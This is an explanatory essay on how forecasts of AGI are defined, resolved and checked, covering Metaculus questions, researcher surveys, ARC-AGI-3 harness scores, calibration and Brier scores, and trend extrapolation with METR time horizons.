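Robots are improving quickly, but on much easier work than fitting together the small parts of a model car by hand. Import AI (2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic's Claude models directed a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and people working with it took 181 minutes to complete them. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes.

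The two written tests have become less useful. Leading models average above 90% on the exam questions, but the answer key contains mistakes, so many in virology that a system with perfect knowledge might score below 75% in that subject. Developers have mostly stopped reporting APPS scores in favour of harder tests. OpenAI's launch results for Astra, for example, list six coding measures, none of which is APPS. Today's models may well pass APPS, but few people still run it because it has become too easy.

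Someone must also decide whether a system has met the conditions. The harder question can be resolved in three ways: a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses. Brockman's remarks don't qualify as a developer's statement, because he said that Astra might be AGI but didn't say that it could build a model car, which is one of the criteria. If no developer has a reason to attempt the full list, the decision may fall to the question's author and the two experts.

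Even a clear verdict might be little evidence of whether AGI in the usual sense has arrived. None of the conditions involves a project lasting weeks, so a system could meet all of them and still be unable to do most jobs. Another system could do most office work but fail because it can't pass for a human. Manifold's very small market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance of yes. Its resolution also depends on judgement, specifically whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

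Metaculus users have nevertheless kept forecasting both questions. The table shows their median dates.

| Source and date of the figures | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
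| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The median for weakly general AI shifted later by 14 months between August 2025 and June 2026, then earlier by almost ten months between June and October. The median for the harder question barely changed until June 2026, then shifted earlier by more than two years. OpenAI released Astra during those last four months, but the medians alone don't show what changed people's minds.

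In October 2026, forecasters also gave a 25% chance that the date for weakly general AI would turn out to be 23 September 2026 or earlier. A past date is possible because the question resolves to the day developers first publicly described the system, even if judges accept it only later. Some forecasters may think an existing model already qualifies, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

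The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for the easier question, down from October 2042 about a year before. January 2026 has also passed without a resolution, but missing a median date is only mild evidence against a forecast.

### A 69-year gap between two survey questions

Surveys of AI researchers describe a state of the world instead of setting tests. The largest series comes from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals for the 2023 wave. Each respondent saw only some of the questions. Some estimated the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and others estimated the chance that it would happen by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the question differently can move the estimates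 by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Changing the definition moves the forecast dates much further. The median is 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Forecasts made a year earlier had medians of 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too. Full automation should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and it is hard to see why respondents would expect it later. Sarma and colleagues read deployment into full automation, but this can explain the gap only if many respondents ignored the instruction, given on both questions, to think about what was feasible and not about what people would adopt. Perhaps thinking about a whole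 occupation, such as surgery, reminded respondents of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not.

The gap also makes the survey hard to check against events. Suppose machines become able to do every task, and therefore every job, in 2060. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence would have been 13 years too early and the median forecast for full automation 56 years too late, even though the two questions describe nearly the same event. Someone defending the researchers' record could cite whichever question suited them.

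So a date from one of these surveys partly reflects the wording of the question. A ten-year difference between two surveys means little unless they asked the same question in the same way. It is more useful to compare answers to the same wording over time. Between 2022 and 2023, both medians moved earlier, by 13 and 48 years.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman's case for Astra rested partly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

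The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

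OpenAI's launch post listed the 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote explained that Astra had run with changed settings, which OpenAI said better matched real-world performance and did not specifically target the benchmark. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, still an eightfold increase. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so other companies' models also gain this way.

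Both of Astra's scores are correct, and both ways of testing it are reasonable. A person playing these games remembers their thinking from the previous move, so making a model depend on its notes looks like an artificial handicap. Any developer can also use the features in OpenAI's adapter. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness, without help from software designed around it. By that standard, 62.7% counts against Astra. A forecaster can avoid the dispute by saying beforehand whether the forecast is about a model alone or a model with any software its developer supplies.

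Accepting the 99.9% score would not have made Astra AGI either. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas these games have fixed rules and definite goals. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and after testing Astra it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for something defined as general. He also said he was very confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That claim is useful because anyone with access to Astra can check it. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But without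 a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either.

OpenAI and its partners are not neutral judges. Walsh suggests that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but has also said it is "sort of" here.

### Bets on lists of tasks

People who disagree about AGI can avoid the word and bet on particular tasks. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made such a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and a panel of judges will decide whether it can. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and learning the basics of almost any new video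 game within hours.

Three other tasks require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three even if it manages the other seven. The bet, which remains open until its deadline, could therefore depend on whether the judges think a novel is good enough. A list of tasks is supposed to prevent that kind of disagreement. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 offer some support for Brundage's case on video games, but commercial games are far more varied.

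The result of Marcus's bet won't settle whether AGI exists. AI could do most paid work without being able to write a great novel, so Marcus might win even after AGI had arrived by OpenAI's definition. AI could also do eight of the tasks and still be unreliable in ordinary jobs.

*Hurtling through 2026*, in which a forecaster checks earlier predictions of what AI would do in 2026, shows that success is easier to establish on some tasks than on others. One item was to solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where experts can check the proof. Another was to make, from a one-paragraph prompt, either a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* or a visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen*. The forecaster has to judge that item by personal taste, and it had not happened as of August 2026.

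A less demanding prediction about games was harder to score. According to two AI models the forecaster consulted, it had probably come true early, because games advertised as almost entirely AI-made were already on sale. The forecaster suspected that most of those games had taken more human guidance than the single paragraph the prediction allowed. Products are rarely made under the conditions a prediction sets, so someone usually has to either run a dedicated test or guess.

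### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI is near often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. They say sceptics name a test that AI can't pass, then dismiss it once AI does. There is some evidence for this. The four conditions in Metaculus's easier question once defined AGI, under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, but now define only "weakly general AI". In early 2025 the sceptic who predicted no AGI by 2030 cited scores near zero on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, as a sign of how weak AI models were. OpenAI now reports that Astra scores 95% on it.

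Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI would continue to need more moves than people to solve a new game. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The foundation called this a major milestone and is now considering what its next benchmarks should test.

Sceptics reply that the early tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. People chose them because humans who do well on them tend to be good at other things too. A machine can do well on such a test without having those other abilities. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, could do almost nothing else.

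This reply is consistent with Bayes' theorem only up to a point. Suppose a sceptic gives a new system a 20% chance of being generally intelligent. A generally intelligent system would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a narrower one would pass it 40% of the time. The sceptic's estimate should fall to about 2% if the system fails and rise to about 37% if it passes. Failing is strong evidence against general intelligence and passing is weaker evidence for it, so a sceptic can consistently cite a failure and still doubt a system that passes. But a sceptic who counts a failure as evidence against general intelligence must also count a pass as some evidence for it.

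What people said beforehand also matters. ARC Prize published its warning about near-perfect scores before any model achieved one, and the sceptic who cited ARC-AGI-2 had written that even 100% would not show that a system was AGI. Neither changed the standard afterwards. But someone who rejects every test and can't name any result that would count makes the claim "AGI has not arrived" impossible to refute.

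People who believe AGI will arrive soon can lower the standard for what counts as AGI. In 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen declared that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI, and a day later wrote that he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it that. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treats that score as conclusive evidence against his claim. It also predicts that some people who expected AGI within five years will declare a model AGI when it clearly isn't, to avoid admitting a mistake.

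Fixed criteria limit both manoeuvres. Metaculus renamed its easier question but kept the conditions, so people can still score a forecast from 2020 against them, whatever they call the system that qualifies.

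## Can past and short-range forecasts test a long-range one?

Even with clear resolution criteria, nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2035 until AGI arrives or 2035 ends. People who need to judge the forecast sooner can look at how earlier predictions of AGI turned out, or at how well the same forecaster has predicted smaller developments a year or two ahead.

### The record of predicted dates

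In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied AI predictions going back to 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance in a probability forecast, and the median answer in a survey. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

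The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations of how people choose such dates. The first is that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support this, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second is that AI always seems 15 to 25 years away, close enough to make the predictor's work important but too far off to embarrass them during their career. The data gave this weak support. Of the predictions they classed as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) of the others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

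A mistake led Armstrong and Sotala to conclude that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether the prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title and pointed out that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data.

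Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, although some are very small. But the table doesn't show which group is more accurate, because AGI had not arrived and nobody could check the later dates. Even without the mistake, the original comparison could only have shown whether experts and non-experts name similar dates.

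The collection also contained duplicates, survey summaries, repeated predictions by the same person and entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group removed these and made a few additions, leaving 65 predictions. Predictions from before and after 2000 still placed AI about equally far ahead. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all placed AI closer than the median distance of 30 years. That would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

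AI Impacts also found that people who make public predictions give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys, perhaps because people who expect AI soon have more reason to speak up. A 1970s survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions of that period, and suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The famous failed predictions therefore make experts of the time look more mistaken than they were.

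A forecast that always puts AGI 20 years away can be legitimate. If AGI had the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year, its median arrival date would always be about 20 years ahead, and there would be a one-in-eight chance of waiting more than 60 years.

In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. This is close to a modern definition of AGI, with physical work included, and the prediction had plainly failed by 1980. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had made a shorter-range forecast, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took until 1997. So by 1968, twelve years before the longer forecast came due, there was already evidence that Simon overestimated how fast AI would progress.

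Some recent forecasts covered much shorter periods. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of claims that came due that year, grades his claim as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems as well as he does. He offered large bets that his company would have it by the end of 2025, but it did not.

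In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use all the digital interfaces that people use, and work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. They would also control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Anthropic gave no probability and named no judge. Outsiders can test whether a system uses a computer well, but they will probably argue about whether it matches a Nobel laureate in most fields. If the spring of 2027 passes without such a system, that will be a reason to trust Anthropic's dates less, but much weaker evidence about whether AGI could arrive in 2029.

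### Calibration and the Brier score

One failed forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster who allowed for being wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* also records a 60% forecast that, in 2025, one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems. None did, but someone who says 60% expects to be wrong two times in five, so judging their accuracy takes many forecasts.

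A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Someone can be calibrated and still know very little. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

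Suppose three people forecast the same 20 events, of which six happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% for all 20 events (6 happen) | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 50% for ten events (5 happen), 10% for the other ten (1 happens) | Yes | 0.17 |
| Carla | 90% for the first ten events (5 happen), 10% for the other ten (1 happens) | No | 0.25 |

Each of Ben's first ten forecasts adds 0.25. Among the other ten, the event that happened adds 0.81 and the nine that didn't happen add 0.01 each. The total is 3.4, an average of 0.17 over the 20 forecasts. Anna knew only how common such events are, whereas Ben also knew something about which ones were likely. Carla sorted the events exactly as Ben did, but because she was overconfident, her score was no better than that of someone who always says 50%.

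Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If someone believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

Both measures need many outcomes. A calibrated person who makes 25 independent forecasts at 80% will usually be right 18 to 22 times. If someone is right only 15 times, we have good reason to doubt that they are calibrated. But a 60% forecast of AGI by the end of 2029 will produce one score, 0.16 if AGI arrives by then or 0.36 if it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

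### Can someone who knows nothing pass the test?

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can build a long, well-calibrated record without understanding the subject. Suppose someone announces the chance of rain every day, choosing from a fixed list such as 0%, 10%, 20%, up to 100%. The forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, and may pick between forecasts at random. Over a long enough period, the forecaster can become almost certain to be calibrated to within about the gap between values on the list. This holds for any pattern of weather, even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and past forecasts chooses it, as long as the opponent can't foresee that day's random pick.

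A later and simpler proof shows how. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when the forecaster said 40%, and on fewer than 50% of the days when they said 50%. The forecaster now picks one of these two values at random. Rain would improve the record at 50% and worsen it at 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. The forecaster sets the odds of each choice according to the size of the two errors, so that these effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather. The random choice is essential because the opponent could otherwise send rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep every other day dry.

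In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) reached a similar result for Popper's standard. In their model, Alice knows nothing about the process she wants to predict and hires Bob, who may or may not be an expert. She accepts only a falsifiable theory. A theory gives probabilities for the next outcome after every possible history, and it is falsifiable if, after any history, it rules out some further sequence of outcomes. Bob receives a reward for delivering such a theory and a penalty if events ever contradict it.

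The other assumptions make things as hard as possible for an ignorant Bob. Alice collects data forever and can set the penalty as high as she likes, and Bob judges each plan by its worst case. Even so, he can always accept her offer and expect to gain if he can choose his theory at random.

Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 working paper of the same title explains the trick with an urn containing balls of several colours. Bob has to declare at least one colour impossible. If there are 20 colours and he picks one at random, the ball Alice draws will refute him only 5% of the time, whatever the urn contains. With endless data, he needs to rule out longer and longer sequences. Suppose each outcome is a 0 or a 1. Bob could rule out one random sequence for the first 10 outcomes, then one for the next 11, the next 12, and so on. The chances of refutation are 1 in 1,024, then 1 in 2,048, and so on,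 and they add up to less than 0.2%.

An AGI forecaster could do something similar by claiming that "AGI will not first arrive in 2037." The claim is falsifiable, but if the forecaster picked 2037 at random from the next 25 years, it has at most a 4% chance of proving false. Demanding a bolder claim doesn't help Alice in the model. If Bob must rule out 24 of the 25 years, he will fail 96% of the time even if he is a real expert who knows that all 25 are equally likely. To attract such an expert, Alice has to offer a reward big enough to cover that risk, which will also attract an ignorant Bob. Readers of AGI forecasts can avoid this problem because they don't have to pay anyone for naming a single year, so an expert who thinks all the years are equally likely can say so.

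Paying Bob when his theory agrees with the data, without ever penalising him later, doesn't separate experts from impostors either. This result assumes that payments are bounded and that those in the distant future matter little. But Olszewski and Sandroni found a penalty that does work, which they explain using Popper's example of white swans. Each year without AGI is a white swan, and its arrival is the first swan of another colour. Alice uses Bob's theory to find a year after which AGI has at most a 1% chance of first arriving. She penalises him if it first arrives after that year, and pays him a little more than the expected penalty under his theory. An informed Bob therefore expects to gain. An ignorant Bob who fears the worst refuses, because AGI might always arrive later than any year he is likely to pick.

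This does little to test AGI forecasts, since a less fearful impostor could name the year 3000 and never face the penalty. Setting a deadline for her tests wouldn't solve Alice's problem either. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) proved that if she allows every possible theory and uses a test that won't reject the true one, an ignorant expert can keep passing for any number of periods fixed in advance.

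So neither good calibration nor a willingness to name a refuting observation proves that an AGI forecaster knows anything. But the theorems don't show that actual forecasters are ignorant or that their records are worthless. Foster and Vohra's method needs repeated forecasts with regular feedback, so it can't help anyone date the first AGI. It also doesn't guarantee a good Brier score, so an impostor could match Ben's calibration and still score worse on the same questions. Alice, meanwhile, starts with no idea which theories are plausible. If she knew that one of two theories was true, she could look for outcomes to which they give very different probabilities. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue that falsifiability itself regains some power to expose worthless theories if real experts can acquire further knowledge.

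### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

*AI 2027* includes many checkable predictions in its story so that people can compare it with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the result as a pace, where 100% means that AI progressed as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. The group's overall estimate for 2025 was roughly 65%.

The scenario's accuracy varied widely between measures. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's time horizon was 66% as fast as in a graph the group had published, but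 104% as fast as in a later version that corrected an error in the graph.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category equally produced 58% to 66%. Weighting each of the 15 predictions equally produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of those predictions were about compute, which the group thought was too many.

The lowest grade, 17%, concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the grade was so low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. The group had found that AI was helping less than it had thought when it wrote the scenario, which is a different mistake from expecting AI to improve too quickly.

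In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. Dropping them was reasonable, because old predictions are weak evidence of the present pace, but it means that the increase doesn't purely reflect faster progress. They also acknowledged that some predictions had been wrong. The Chinese government had not, as far as they knew, merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and public concern about AI had grown much less than predicted.

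By November, Lifland and colleagues had used METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up AI development as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. Nine months earlier, a closely related measure had received the scenario's worst grade. METR's estimate is very uncertain, so this result may change too.

Converting a pace into a date assumes that the world will follow the scenario's steps, only at a different speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated in August that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo noted that 60% would put it in early 2028. But the scenario could score well for 2025 even if a later step turns out to be much harder than the early ones. The scenario was also never a complete forecast. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was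 similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that there was a trade-off between giving detail and being likely to be right.

Kokotajlo's earlier record is part of the case for taking the scenario seriously. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the period through 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right. Among the exceptions, American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than he had written, and a wave of AI propaganda never arrived. This is impressive, but people chose to talk about his story after it had done well. If 100 people each published a scenario with a 3% chance of doing that well by luck, the chance of at least one success would be 95%.

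AI Digest avoided this problem in its survey by scoring everyone who took part. The 421 participants, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
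| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

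The median forecasts were very close on two benchmarks and not far off on two others. They were much worse outside the benchmarks. Revenue was nearly twice its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast.

Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median estimates were 60% for computer security, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three. These estimates have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the participants' forecasting skill.

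Some people also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the true value on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. Everyone was predicting the same few numbers, so these percentages are weaker evidence than hundreds of separate tests would be. If one company had a surprisingly good year, most of the revenue ranges would fail together.

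Half the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the other half did. The group with longer timelines scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). A year of outcomes therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either group's view of when AGI will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel began only in 2025, so its record is still a weak test of its median forecast of 2050. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the institute asked superforecasters and AI experts when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress, but the outcome favours the experts, who had given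 it almost four times the probability. That is some reason to suspect that the superforecasters' AGI dates are too late as well, but only if progress at competition mathematics is a guide to progress at ordinary work.

### Does accuracy transfer to AGI dates?

The survey participants had good data on benchmarks and could extend recent improvements by a year. AGI forecasters have to predict something much further away that has never happened. Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on when experts do well. Quick feedback is one of the most important conditions, and experts also do better on repeated tasks than on unique ones. Benchmark forecasting offers both quick feedback and repetition, so people can become good at it through practice, which isn't possible when predicting the first AGI.

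Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that takes only work and money from progress that needs a new idea. People can often predict the first kind quite well, as with the steady improvement of chips. They can't predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical conjecture, because nobody knows what idea the proof needs. Skill at predicting benchmark scores is therefore useful for predicting when AGI will arrive if AGI requires only more of the work that improves those scores, but it covers only part of the problem if AGI also requires an unknown idea.

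Two theories can give AGI dates decades apart and still make the same predictions for the next two years. Suppose that at the end of 2026 the best AI systems reliably complete software tasks that take a person four hours, and everyone expects this task length to double every six months. On the "work" theory, AGI arrives when the task length reaches about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. On the "idea" theory, AGI also needs a way for machines to learn a job over months, as people do. This theory assumes that researchers have a 2% chance of finding one each year, and that nobody would recognise it until a finished AGI worked.

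| End of year | Task length on both theories | Chance of AGI so far, "work" theory | Chance of AGI so far, "idea" theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 hours | 0% | 0% |
| 2027 | 16 hours | 0% | 0% |
| 2028 | 64 hours | 0% | 0% |
| 2031 | 4,096 hours | 100% | 10% |
| 2050 | – | 100% | 38% |

The "work" theory puts AGI in the middle of 2031, while the "idea" theory has a median of about 2061. Both predict that AI will be able to do 64-hour tasks by the end of 2028. If it can, that won't be evidence for early AGI, and a reader who gave each theory a 50% chance in 2026 should still do so. If task length stalls at 20 hours instead, both theories will have been wrong about the trend, and the reader will again have no reason to prefer one.

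Real forecasters disagree in much the same way. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks track progress towards AGI. RE-Bench, for instance, gives a system one clearly defined problem and quick feedback on its attempts, whereas AI researchers work with millions of lines of code and often have several tasks in progress. Outscoring human experts on RE-Bench therefore doesn't show that AI can replace them.

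The revenue figures complicate this argument. Customers spent nearly twice as much as forecasters predicted, when we might expect them to spend less than predicted if AI were improving only at artificial tests. Revenue is a more direct sign of useful work than a benchmark score is, but a company can earn a great deal from a tool that helps people do their jobs and can't do those jobs alone.

Even a model that gets most of its intermediate predictions right can give the wrong date. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train a human-level AI. According to a later review of her model, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on how much developers would spend and how much compute each dollar would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by about 30% a year,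 and the review found that the true figure was 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243, a 65-fold difference. The review concluded that this error was enough to make her whole estimate wrong. Yet Cotra finished third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, so skill at one-year forecasts doesn't guarantee a correct long-range model.

More data won't necessarily narrow the range of AGI dates. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence should make the AI Futures Project's forecast for an Automated Coder less uncertain, the project replied that it should on average, but that slower progress than expected could make the forecast more uncertain by spreading the probability over more distant years.

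Short-range forecasts can test a long-range theory when its rivals predict something different. In the invented example, people could test how well AI systems learn an unfamiliar job over three months. Suppose the "work" theory implies an 80% chance that a system will pass the test by the end of 2028, and the "idea" theory implies 10%. A pass would raise a reader's confidence in the "work" theory from 50% to about 89%, and a failure would lower it to about 18%. The result would be better evidence for choosing between the theories than any number of accurate forecasts of task length.

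## How do trend extrapolations reach a date, and what do they assume?

Forecasters use trends to estimate when AGI will arrive in four steps. They choose something measurable, fit a curve to its past values, extend the curve, and add a linking assumption about how the measured value relates to AGI. Data can guide the first three steps, but the linking assumption has to come from a theory of what AGI requires.

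### How METR measures a time horizon

Choosing a measure is hard because, as Sarma and colleagues note, AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, and scores on an old test can't be joined to scores on a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone studying speech-recognition scores in 2013, who could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

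METR placed tasks of every difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues combined small steps of software work lasting 1 to 30 seconds, longer programming tasks, and research problems that experts worked on for eight hours. They timed people on the tasks and recorded how often each AI model succeeded at them.

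They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. This S-shaped curve falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. It can take the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *k* is 1, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then perform as follows.

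| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 38 minutes | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 3 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 48 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The horizon describes the tasks, not how long the AI runs. A model might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that reliability is the main weakness of current AI. The threshold matters a lot for a model's usefulness, since a 12-hour horizon at 50% in the table shrinks to 38 minutes at 95%. It matters less for the trend, provided the curve keeps its shape, because the horizons at different thresholds then stay in fixed proportion and double at the same rate.

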